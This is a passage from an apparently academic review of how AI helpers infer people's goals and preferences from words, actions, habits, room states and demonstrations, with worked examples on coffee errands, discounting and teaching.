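A helper needs to act on what it infers, and it is in a different position from someone watching a film of the team. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built a helper called CLIPS on the same idea of a joint plan. They noticed that if the helper counts its own behaviour as evidence, it can talk itself into uselessness. Having done nothing so far, it infers that the person must want something for which no help is necessary. Their update therefore includes the person's actions $a^h_t$ and words $u_t$, but not the helper's actions:

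$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(g, \pi)\prod_{t} P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\,P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi)$$

(Terms for how the world changes, and for whether the person speaks at all, are omitted here.)

Long utterances take effort, so CLIPS assumes that people mention only a few of the important steps. This lets it complete a partial request. In one maze, the player asks for a red key but needs two to reach the only gem that would explain the request, and CLIPS fetches both. In a simulated household, a person puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" A helper that saw this can infer that the person wants three of each.

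Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the method on 30 maze problems and 25 household problems. The table gives the average probability assigned to the person's true goal.

| Observer | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, using words and actions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| The same model, using words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| The same model, using actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | Not tested |

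A perfect score was impossible because in some problems the evidence fits more than one goal. But a helper can often act well without knowing the goal. CLIPS chooses the action it expects to require the least effort from the person, averaged over the goals it still considers possible. When asked to open "the red door" when there were two red doors, it chose the one that led to both of the gems the person might want. In the maze, plans made with CLIPS reached the goal 1.26 to 1.68 times faster than plans made by the simpler methods, including versions that took the instruction literally.

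Both models use a list of goals that the researchers wrote in advance, which is practical for four gems but not for a shopping trip. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, have a language model propose goals in ordinary sentences as a conversation goes on. They measure how well a remark fits a goal by prompting the language model to play a person with that goal and reading off the probability of the remark. They also include a candidate with no stated goal. When that candidate explains the remark best, the list is probably missing a goal, and the program prompts the language model for new ones.

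### Instructing and describing

Someone who delegates a task can give the helper an instruction, such as "Get me a flat white from the café on the left," or describe a preference, such as "I like strong coffee," and let the helper decide what to get. If that café is closed, the helper can still use the preference to choose a drink somewhere else.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, worked out when each serves the speaker better. They assume that a speaker chooses words for the reward the listener will earn after hearing them. If the listener is going to make $H$ choices, the first in a situation the speaker can see and the others in situations nobody has seen yet, an utterance $u$ has an average value per choice of

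$$U(u) = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{H}\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u)$$

They call $H$ the horizon and use it to measure how much autonomy the listener has. Suppose an instruction is worth 2 on today's errand and nothing afterwards, while a description is worth 1.5 today and 1 on each later errand. For a single errand, the instruction is worth more, at 2 compared with 1.5. Over two errands, the description has the higher average per errand, at 1.25 compared with 1, and over ten the averages are 1.05 and 0.2.

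In their experiment, people played a guide helping tourists pick mushrooms, whose value depended on their colour and pattern. The guide could give an instruction, naming a mushroom to pick, or a description, stating what one feature was worth. The guide knew whether the tourist would visit only the patch in view or go on to one or three unknown patches. The 99 participants who remained after screening produced 2,772 messages. They favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting one patch and descriptions when there were more to come, and all but three used both.

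The choice between the two is also evidence. If a guide tells a tourist to take the spotted red mushroom, the tourist can infer that it is the best of those in view, but little about whether the guide likes spots, because the others may be poisonous. Sumers and colleagues therefore built a listener that infers the horizon and the rewards together. An instruction suggests that the speaker is thinking about the present patch, so the listener generalises cautiously from it. On future patches this listener earned an average reward of 0.94 from the participants' messages, compared with 0.79 for one that took the messages literally. It also did very slightly better than a listener that knew how many patches each tourist would visit, presumably because participants did not follow the theory exactly.

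Assuming the wrong horizon can hurt a listener's performance. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a speaker who cared only about the patch in view. Listeners that assumed a longer horizon read too much into what they heard and did worse than the literal listener. The effect was smaller with real speakers. Two listeners that assumed a fixed horizon throughout scored 0.83 and 0.91, both still above the literal listener.

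Participants regularly chose a true description even when exaggerating, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1, would have led the listener to choose better. The theory predicts exaggeration in these cases because it assumes that the speaker cares only about the listener's reward. An observer can therefore take descriptions more literally than the theory implies.

### Short prompts for long tasks

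AI agents now carry out research, programming and household planning from a few lines of text. As in the coffee example, a short request takes less effort to make but is less likely to get the person what they want, because the agent has to guess what they left out.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines what people leave out of their requests. It draws on two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches the literature and writes a long report with citations. The researchers reworded 203 requests after seeing an answer, and in 176 cases the last version contained something the first did not. Of those 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or a population, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference about the answer, such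 as what to compare (some lacked more than one). The sample is small and includes only requests that somebody reworded, so it cannot show how often people's requests are incomplete.

It does show that silence is weak evidence of indifference. These users didn't mention the period in their first request, but added it once they saw a report that ignored it. Some may have forgotten it, and others may not have known that the choice existed until they read the answer. Users in the second group had no settled preference when they made the first request, so even a perfect observer could not have found one in it.

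To measure the effect of omitting such details, Wen and colleagues removed them from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. They scored every answer against the needs expressed in the full question. Removing the scope or making the technical terms vaguer lowered scores substantially for most agents and benchmarks, while removing preferences about the answer usually lowered them less. The accuracy of the citations did not change significantly, even when the reports met the user's needs less well.

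The search records suggest how this happened. When the request contained less information, the agents took fewer search terms from it and used more that appeared neither in the request nor in anything they had read. Those terms presumably came from what they had learned in training. Bayes' rule also prescribes relying more on the prior when there is little evidence, but this gives good results only if the prior resembles the user. A careful Bayesian would also have noticed how uncertain it was, but the agents usually gave no sign of recognising that anything was missing. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

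Stating the assumption did not reliably help. In three of four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had not noticed the gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is serious, which would explain the larger losses even if the assumptions themselves did no harm. Two of the three agents were small models, and stronger models have since overtaken the third, GPT-5.4, so current agents may notice more gaps.

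### When the helper should ask

A helper can ask for information that a request leaves out, but asking about everything defeats the purpose of delegating. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, report that models given only prompting tend either to ask for clarification on every query or to ask questions too vague to recover the missing information. They train models on both when to ask and what to ask, rewarding a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer.

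Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat the decision as a calculation within an assistance game, in which the helper shares the person's reward function but doesn't know what it is. The helper asks only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}\ \text{after the answer}\big] - C(\text{question}) - C(\text{answer}) > V_{\text{act}}\ \text{now}$$

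where $V_{\text{act}}$ is the expected value of acting on what the helper believes and $C$ is the cost to the person of reading or writing a message.

Suppose a colleague fetching coffee is 70 per cent sure that the person takes milk. The right coffee is worth 2, the wrong one is worth nothing, and asking subtracts 0.3 in total. Guessing is worth 1.4 on average and asking is worth 1.7, so the colleague should ask. If the person only slightly prefers milk, so that the wrong coffee is still worth 1.8, guessing is worth 1.94 and the colleague should guess. The colleague is equally uncertain in both cases, so someone following the rule "ask until you are sure" would also ask in the second case, where the answer hardly matters.

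Guessing is also worth more when mistakes can be corrected. If the person can send a wrong coffee back at a loss of 0.5, guessing in the first case is worth $0.7 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 1.5 = 1.85$, which is more than asking is worth. But some mistakes can't be undone, and *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) gives irreversible errors by agents that use software tools as a reason to settle ambiguities before acting.

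Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of some users, it satisfied 59 per cent of those users' preferences and 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Even a helper that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than the new method. The new method still failed to satisfy more than two in five preferences, and language models played the users, who may be more patient and consistent than real people.

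In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, users could sometimes correct a wrong answer. Only the new method took advantage of this by asking for fewer clarifications overall. Ordinary reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-mini, rarely asked for clarification once their reasoning effort was set above low. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think the models used the extra effort to write a better answer, and little of it to check whether they had understood the question.

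A helper that asks questions also changes which tasks people will hand over, and so what a request reveals. Suppose that in the original coffee example the colleague's questions raise the effort of asking from 1 to 2 and the chance of success from 80 to 95 per cent. People now delegate when the coffee is worth between about 2.1 and 40 to them, instead of between 1.25 and 15. Given a choice between the two colleagues, they would prefer the one who asks questions only if they value the coffee at more than about 6.7.

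## Routines, habits and arrangements made in advance

A person who fills a coffee machine and sets its timer every evening may just want coffee in the morning, which makes setting the timer an *arrangement*, an act whose benefit comes later. They may have done it for so many years that they no longer think about it, which makes it a *habit*. Or they may have resolved to give up pastries and know that without coffee at home they would go to the bakery and buy one. That makes it a *commitment*, an act that protects a present preference against later temptation.

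An observer could watch a hundred identical evenings without learning which of these it is. A change of circumstances is more informative.

| Change | Arrangement | Habit | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person will be away tomorrow morning | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| The bakery closes for good | Continues | Continues | Stops |

### Horizons that end too soon

Suppose a person can program a coffee machine once to make coffee every morning. Programming it takes 3 units of effort tonight and saves 1 unit each morning, so the net saving over $n$ mornings is $n - 3$ units. An observer whose model ends after tomorrow's breakfast calculates a net saving of −2 and has to conclude that programming the machine is a mistake. The person breaks even over three mornings, and programming the machine is sensible over any longer horizon.

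Suppose a person can either program the machine or leave it alone, and $\beta = 1$. An observer who counts one morning predicts a 12 per cent chance that the person will program it, while an observer who counts ten mornings predicts a chance of more than 99.9 per cent.

The observer with the short horizon can also explain the act by assuming that the person likes programming machines. Suppose this observer starts with a probability of 10 per cent that the person gets 4 units of pleasure from it. After one evening the probability is 45 per cent. If the person goes on to program the heating and the lights, with the same effort and savings, it reaches 98 per cent, so more data makes this observer more confident in a false explanation. For the observer who counts ten mornings, the probability stays at about 10 per cent throughout.

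The same error can occur whenever a model ends before the benefit arrives, because an observer using it can then attribute the reward only to the act itself. A student revising for an exam appears to enjoy revision, and someone saving for a house appears to enjoy going without holidays. A robot that mistook means for ends in this way might leave a coffee machine unprogrammed so that its owner could enjoy programming it. An observer can test whether a person values the means by supplying the end without it. If the machine is already programmed, a person who only wants coffee will leave the settings alone.

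A longer horizon requires an assumption about patience. If the person discounts each day by a factor $\gamma$, an endless run of mornings, each worth 1, is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ tonight, which is more than 3 only if $\gamma$ is above 0.75. Someone who leaves the machine unprogrammed may be less patient than that, or may be moving out soon.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

People also look further ahead in some situations than in others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) models this with one reward function and several simulated planners. In its pedestrian task, four planners add up rewards over different numbers of steps, from two to ten, and each uses a learned estimate for anything beyond its limit. The model then mixes the planners in proportions that depend on the situation.

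The data came from 52 people steering a pedestrian across a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The table shows how often people took the action that each model predicted as most likely, in episodes not used for training.

| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, planning over the whole future | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One limited depth for everyone | 61.0% | 65.4% |
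| Several depths, in fixed proportions within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, in proportions that vary by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Varying the depth by situation improved predictions of actions in both tasks, although a program that only copies actions predicted them better still. Copying doesn't reveal what the person wants, so the recovered reward matters more here, but it hardly changed. The rewards from the new model and the standard method had an average correlation of 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 on the highway. The correlation between repeated runs of a single method was only slightly higher for pedestrians, at about 0.80 to 0.85, and no higher on the highway.

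This looks very different from the coffee machine example, where the wrong horizon led the observer to infer a taste for programming, probably because the standard method assumes too much foresight and that observer assumed too little. A model that assumes too much foresight can still include the later benefit. In the pedestrian task, both recovered reward functions favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues compared, even though participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them. Both methods thus treated waiting as a means of getting across safely. Nobody knows the participants' true reward functions, so we cannot directly check which method came closer.

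The inferred planning depths may also be related to people's anxiety and impulsiveness, but the evidence is weak. Pedestrian players whose depth varied less reported more anxiety (a correlation of −0.30), but the link was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores in the game. More impulsive people shifted towards deeper planning near other cars on the highway, but this shift varied a lot between training runs.

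### Preferences in the state of a room

Sometimes an observer arrives after the arranging is over. A robot that finds a coffee machine set for seven has seen nobody touch it, but machines rarely set themselves. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into an algorithm called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It starts from one snapshot of a place where a person, Alice, has been living, and asks which reward function makes that snapshot most likely:

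$$P(s_0 \mid R) = \sum_{\tau\ \text{ending in}\ s_0} P(\tau \mid R)$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which the robot finds the room, and $\tau$ is a possible past, a sequence of situations and actions lasting $T$ steps. The algorithm starts with a guess at Alice's rewards and weights every possible past by its probability given that guess and $s_0$. It then works out how ordinary IRL would adjust the guess if each past were a recorded demonstration, changes the guess by the weighted average of these adjustments, and repeats.

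Suppose Alice regularly walks past a vase as she crosses a room. Each crossing has a 20 per cent chance of breaking the vase if she doesn't care about it, and a 1 per cent chance if she does. After ten crossings, the chance that the vase is still intact is 0.11 if she doesn't care and 0.90 if she does. A robot that started with even odds and found the vase intact should then put the probability that she cares at 0.89. After a single crossing, that probability would be only 0.55. If the vase stood in a corner that Alice never passes, it would survive either way, and the robot would learn nothing from finding it intact.

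*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that a snapshot is informative when it shows the results of effort. Keeping a vase intact takes care, so few reward functions lead to an intact vase. Dust on the vase reveals little about what Alice wants, because it gathers under almost any reward function.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left something out. When the robot was told only to reach a door, it walked around a vase in its way. In another test, it had no instructions, found two apples in a basket and picked more. In a third, where a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone, the robot used the remaining battery to keep the train going. A simpler robot, which avoided any change to the room, picked no apples. In a room with a moving train, it immediately broke the train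 to keep it in place.

In the battery test, the algorithm also made the small mistake of treating a means as an end. It inferred that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked having batteries, because a snapshot with one battery missing fits both. This did no harm while the train needed power, but a robot with the same reward function might throw spare batteries away.

The method needs to know a lot about the past:

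- The robot must know how the world works, or it can't tell whether Alice or the wind closed the door.
- The researchers chose by hand which features of a room could matter, such as the number of broken vases.
- Alice must be Boltzmann-rational, so the method has no place for a room that she arranged out of habit.
- The robot needs some idea of how the room looked at the start. When it knew that Alice had begun far from a vase, it learned nothing about the vase and broke it. When it considered every possible starting point equally likely, it left the vase alone, because from some of them she would have had to walk around it.
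- The robot must know roughly how long Alice has been there, $T$. If $T$ is too short, almost any goal could explain the few things she did. If it is too long, the robot still learns what to avoid, but underestimates what she was working towards. Two apples picked in five minutes suggest that she wants apples, while two picked in a whole day suggest that she hardly cares.

The first two requirements are the hardest to meet outside a grid. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the exhaustive list of pasts with neural networks that step backwards in time by guessing the previous action and situation. The networks also learned their own features. The method learned to balance a simulated running robot on its front leg from one snapshot of the robot doing so, which included its joint speeds, though the robot sometimes fell over. On a simpler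 task, running backwards, the method scored 5,730 on average, against 12,443 for a rule that just made the robot's state resemble the snapshot. Simulating the past seems worthwhile mainly when the goal isn't already clear from the snapshot.

Messy rooms are harder to interpret than tidy ones. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it. The mess shows that a clean room is worth less to Bob than the time it would take him to clean it. He might still be delighted if a robot did it, but an algorithm that assumes he wants the room as it is will resist an instruction to tidy up. Shah and colleagues add the inferred rewards to the instructed ones with an adjustable weight, and suggest that a better robot might ask when the two conflict. The method also attributes the state of a room to one person, so in a shared kitchen it would treat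 a compromise between two people as one person's preference.

### Habits as evidence of goals

Psychologists distinguish planning, which works out what an action will lead to, from habit, which repeats actions that were rewarding before. A habit needs only a stored value for each action, such as its average reward so far. Suppose a person has had a hundred coffees worth 2 each at the café on the left, and remembers the coffee at the café on the right as worth 1. The left café then changes its beans, and its coffee is now worth 0.5. If the person always goes where the stored average is higher, they will drink 200 of the worse coffees before the two averages are equal. A habit that gave more weight to recent visits would change sooner. An observer who treats these visits as planned will wrongly conclude that the new coffee is better than the coffee on the right, because the visits only show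 that the old coffee was better.

Researchers test for habits by making a reward worthless and watching whether the behaviour stops. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training continued. Pressing was therefore evidence of wanting food only in the moderately trained rats.

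Gershman and colleagues tested whether onlookers take habit into account when predicting what someone will do. They showed 264 people a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home either twice or eight times, after which a shortcut opened. Most expected the commuter to use it, 94 per cent after two trips and 86 per cent after eight. Real travellers are less flexible, according to work on virtual mazes that the researchers cite. After nine repetitions, most people in those mazes missed half of the shortcuts that later became available.

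Participants did think of habit once they learned that the commuter had ignored the shortcut. In their written explanations, 43 per cent mentioned habit or routine after two trips and 57 per cent after eight. In two follow-ups, other people estimated how likely the commuter was to stick to the old route after 5 to 100 days. When the question mentioned habit, estimates rose with the number of days, from about 30 per cent to about 50 per cent; otherwise, the number of days made no significant difference.

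Participants thought of habit more readily in a story about a door. A new employee hears that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average prediction was 83 if his doors at home opened clockwise and 41 if they opened anticlockwise. With anticlockwise doors at home, the average fell to 33 when he was in a hurry and rose to 64 when he hesitated first.

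In another version he turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a colleague inside for the day. Forty-one people chose an explanation.

| Explanation | Doors at home also turn anticlockwise | Doors at home turn clockwise |
|---|---|---|
| He was used to it | 32 | 9 |
| It was an accident | 8 | 27 |
| He wanted to trap his colleague | 1 | 5 |

One person inferred a goal when a habit could explain the act, compared with five when it couldn't. We would expect this difference if people discount habitual acts as evidence of what someone wants, but the numbers are small, and trapping a colleague is such an odd goal that few would infer it anyway. Another group's blame ratings give indirect support. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the employee's blame at 48 when the act matched his habit and at 69 when it didn't. This group didn't have to say what he wanted, so we still don't know how far people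 discount habits when judging ordinary preferences, such as a taste for one café.

### Temptation and the long way round

A commitment makes sense only if the person expects to change their mind. One well-known model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides a reward by $1 + kd$, where $d$ is the delay and $k$ measures impatience. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23. Someone who discounts this way will choose to wait for the larger sum, but will take the smaller one when the thirtieth day comes. Exponential discounting, which multiplies a reward by the same factor $\gamma$ for every step of delay, is the only form of discounting that rules out all such reversals.

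Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built an observer that allows for these reversals. In their model, the value of action $a$ in state $s$ at delay $d$ is

$$EU_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[EU_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

where $U$ is the undiscounted reward and $a'$ is what the person expects to do next. A *naive* person expects their later self to choose as they would choose now, with every delay counted from today. A *sophisticated* person knows that the later self will count delays afresh, and will feel the pull of whatever is close by then.

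Suppose a doughnut gives 6 units of pleasure at once and takes away 4 a step later, while lunch at a vegetarian café gives 2 at once and 6 a step later. Ignoring delay, lunch is worth 8 and the doughnut 2. The café is four steps away, past the door of the doughnut shop, or six steps away by a detour that avoids it. With $k = 1$, the options look like this:

| Where the person is | Doughnut | Café |
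|---|---|---|
| At the start, taking the direct route | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| At the door of the doughnut shop | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| At the start, taking the detour | – | 1.04 |

The naive person sets off for the café by the direct route and ends up eating a doughnut. The sophisticated person foresees that the direct route would end with a doughnut, worth 1.0, so they take the detour, which is worth slightly more. An observer who assumes consistent planning sees this person waste two steps and may infer that they like walking.

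The detour also limits what the person's preferences can be. If the later benefit of lunch were below 5.7, it wouldn't be worth the longer walk. If it were above 13.3, the person could walk past the doughnuts without giving in and wouldn't need the detour. Evans and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to infer preferences and biases together. They compare many combinations of rewards, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of planner, and use Bayes' rule to find which fit the route. The beliefs can be false. If a noodle shop on the detour is closed, the person may have gone that way to eat there, thinking it was open.

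In one example, a person goes to the doughnut shop twice and then takes a detour to the vegetarian café on a third occasion. An observer that counts choices or assumes consistent planning will infer that the person prefers doughnuts. A model that allows for temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because that preference, combined with temptation, explains the doughnut visits as well as the detour, which a preference for doughnuts doesn't explain.

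Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this could be an even split, but it is far from the preference for doughnuts that one would infer from a simple count. In another experiment, 120 people had already seen the person choose the café twice, and they rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation of the two routes. When 71 people without that background wrote their own explanations, they mostly mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences. The model also favoured these explanations, because temptation explains the routes only if the rewards fall within a narrow range.

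Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences match those of onlookers, who can be wrong, as they seem to have been about the commuter. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard. They also treat the undiscounted rewards as the person's real preferences. This assumption fits their example of a smoker who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette, but it is less obviously right for someone who eats the doughnut and regrets nothing. The detour is stronger evidence than regret because the person made an effort to keep the later choice out of reach.

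### What behaviour leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, add a third kind of planner. A *resolute* person makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, whatever they feel later. In their gym example, joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later is $30$. With $k = 1$, the plan to join and exercise is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better.

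The resolute person joins the gym and exercises, the naive person joins but goes home instead, and the sophisticated person never joins, although all three have the same reward function. A consistent planner would never join only to go home, so an observer who assumes consistency must attribute the naive person's membership to error or to enjoyment of joining gyms. To the same observer, the sophisticated person seems to have no interest in fitness.

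Suppose the gym also sells a contract that costs 0.5 more and fines members 2 if they go home without exercising. The fine makes exercising, at −1, better than going home, at −2, so the contract is worth 0.5 to the sophisticated person, who signs. Naive and resolute people expect to exercise anyway and choose the cheaper membership. On the usual model, nobody should want the contract, since it costs more and can only take money away. Signing it shows that a person wants to exercise but doesn't trust themselves to do it.

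Even an observer who knows exactly how a person discounts future rewards can't rule out reward changes that cancel, like those in the earlier example of a worker choosing between two cafés worth 2 and 1. But such changes cancel only under the person's own discounting. If staying at the desk is worth 0 and leads to no further rewards, and rewards one step away count for half, then raising the reward for going out by 2.5 and lowering the reward for each café by 5 leaves the worker's behaviour the same. A helper might want to know what the worker would do if they were more patient, with rewards one step away keeping 0.9 of their value. The original rewards would then make going out worth 1.8, while the altered ones would make it worth $2.5 + 0.9 \times (2 - 5) = -0.2$. Since both sets of rewards fit the worker's actual behaviour, the helper can't tell whether the worker would go out for coffee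 if they were more patient.

Skalse and Abate proved that this happens in nearly every task that is certain to end. If two ways of discounting differ in how much they shrink a reward one step away, then for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first and different behaviour under the second. The result covers all three kinds of planner and holds even with unlimited data, as long as the data come from one environment. A short horizon also counts as a way of discounting, one that gives rewards full weight up to some step and none afterwards.

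To infer what a person would choose without temptation, an observer therefore needs other evidence or an assumption about which things can carry a reward. Evans and colleagues attach rewards only to the restaurants, which rules out a separate reward for setting out. This assumption is reasonable for choosing where to have lunch, but a similar one would be wrong for someone who enjoys programming coffee machines.

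## Teaching by demonstration

The same behaviour often fits several reward functions, and an observer may be unable to tell which is right. A person who wants to be understood can choose behaviour that fits only one, and so show the task as well as do it. Psychologists first developed this theory of teaching for people who choose examples, then extended it to people who teach through their actions.

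### Choosing examples

Suppose a teacher has to explain the concept "even numbers" with three examples. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues compare two choices, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Both sets contain only even numbers, and someone drawing even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, is equally likely to produce either. But a learner who sees three 2s will probably conclude that the concept is just the number 2.

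Under Bayes' rule, the teacher's choice of examples can greatly change what the learner infers. Suppose the learner starts with three equally likely concepts: the number 2 alone, the even numbers up to 1,000, and all whole numbers up to 1,000. If the examples are drawn at random from the concept, a given series of three even numbers has a probability of $1/500^3$ under "even numbers" and $1/1000^3$ under "whole numbers". After 2, 18 and 202, "the number 2" is impossible and "even numbers" is eight times as likely as "whole numbers", so the probability of "even numbers" is 0.89. After three 2s, it is about 8 in a billion.

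Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, built a Bayesian theory of teaching on this idea. A teacher who wants the learner to arrive at the hypothesis $h$ chooses the data $d$ with probability

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

When $\alpha$ is 0, the teacher picks at random among correct examples. As it grows, the teacher settles on the examples that make the learner most confident of the truth. A learner who knows that a teacher is choosing in this way applies Bayes' rule to the teacher's choices:

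$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Each formula depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start from random examples and alternate between the two until the answers stop changing. In the number example, a single round with $\alpha = 1$ raises the learner's probability for "even numbers" after 2, 18 and 202 from 0.89 to 0.98, because a teacher of "whole numbers" would usually have included an odd number.

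Teaching can therefore help in two ways. The teacher can choose better examples, and the learner can infer more from the same examples by knowing that someone chose them to be helpful.

Shafto and colleagues found signs that teachers choose informative examples and that learners expect them to. In one game, 18 students marked points on a board to teach someone the position of a rectangle. All points inside the rectangle are equally correct, but two at opposite corners show how big it is. After adjustment for area, corners accounted for 87 per cent of the teachers' inside points, and the zone nearest the rectangle accounted for 97 per cent of their outside points. Learners who believed that a teacher had picked two inside points drew rectangles with those points in the corners. Learners who picked the points themselves did not, but they also saw different points, so beliefs about the teacher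 may not fully explain the difference.

A second experiment avoided this problem. It used lines of varying length, and nearly half of the 28 teachers picked a short, a medium and a long one to represent the category. Another 84 people then saw three lines and judged whether further lines belonged with them. Some saw a teacher's picks and others saw a random selection. Within each group, the researchers told some people that a teacher had chosen the lines and others that the lines were random. People who were told a teacher had chosen the lines accepted a narrower range of lengths, whether or not it was true. So learners interpret examples differently when they believe someone chose them, but the researchers did not measure how often the learners' judgments were right.

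### From examples to paths

*Showing versus Doing* replaces the examples with paths and the concepts with reward functions. Its model has three steps, and the first two are the calculation from the two-café example. First, a person who is only doing the task takes the path $j$, a series of states and actions, with probability $P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$, the product of the usual Boltzmann-rational probabilities. Second, an observer who assumes the person is only doing the task uses Bayes' rule to work out $P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)$, the probability of each reward function given the path.

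The third step is new. A person who is showing the task chooses a path according to what this observer would conclude from it:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

In this step, the teacher considers only what the observer learns, whereas belief-directed planning also counts the task's own rewards. To keep the calculation manageable, Ho and colleagues limit the length of the paths and exclude those that someone doing the task would be very unlikely to take.

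The observer in the second step doesn't know that anyone is teaching, so this model covers the benefit of a better-chosen demonstration but not the extra benefit to a learner who knows that the teacher chose it.

### Two goals on a small grid

An appendix to the paper uses a grid three cells wide and two high to show why one of two equally good paths can be better for teaching. The person starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. They can reach X in two steps by an outer path, left then up, or by an inner path, up then left.

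Suppose that a person doing the task moves in a random direction 20 per cent of the time and otherwise makes the best move, choosing at random if two are equally good. A move into a wall leaves them where they are. With four directions, a single best move has a probability of 0.85, two equally good moves have 0.45 each, and each wrong move has 0.05.

| Path to X | Probability if the goal is X | Probability if the goal is Y | Observer's probability for X |
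|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.3825 | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 | 0.99 |
| Inner | 0.45 × 0.85 = 0.3825 | 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225 | 0.94 |

Someone who is only doing the task takes the two paths equally often. But moving up is also a good start for someone who wants Y, who would need to make only one mistake to follow the inner path but two to follow the outer one. The outer path is therefore better evidence that the person wants X.

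The teacher prefers the outer path more strongly as $\alpha$ increases. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher takes the outer path 50 per cent of the time and the inner path 47 per cent. The split is 62 to 38 with $\alpha = 10$ and 93 to 7 with $\alpha = 50$.

Ho and colleagues state that the outer path is also better evidence when the person doing the task is Boltzmann-rational, but this isn't always true. Suppose the goal is worth 1, $\beta = 1$ and the discount factor is 0.99, with no other penalty for extra steps. The observer then assigns X a probability of 0.70 after the outer path and 0.73 after the inner one. A detour barely reduces the person's reward here, so moving left at the start is hardly a mistake even for someone who wants Y. The inner path leads to a cell with both goals one step away, where the person clearly chooses X over Y. The best demonstration therefore depends on how the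 observer expects people to make mistakes.

Artificial teachers can also learn to choose less ambiguous demonstrations. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) describes a red block close to a green one, with a blue block further away. One goal is to put the blue block close to the red one, and another is to put all three close together. An ordinary teacher moved the blue block to the red one in both cases. A teacher trained to infer its own goals from its demonstrations moved the red block to the blue one for the first goal, and the blue block to the other two for the second. The trained teacher identified its goals from its demonstrations 95.6 per cent of the time, and the ordinary teacher 83.4 per cent.

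### Showing where the goal is

The first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* tested whether people choose paths that make their goal clearer, even when arriving there would reveal it anyway. Online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals and knew which one held the reward. Some earned a bonus for reaching it. Others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did.

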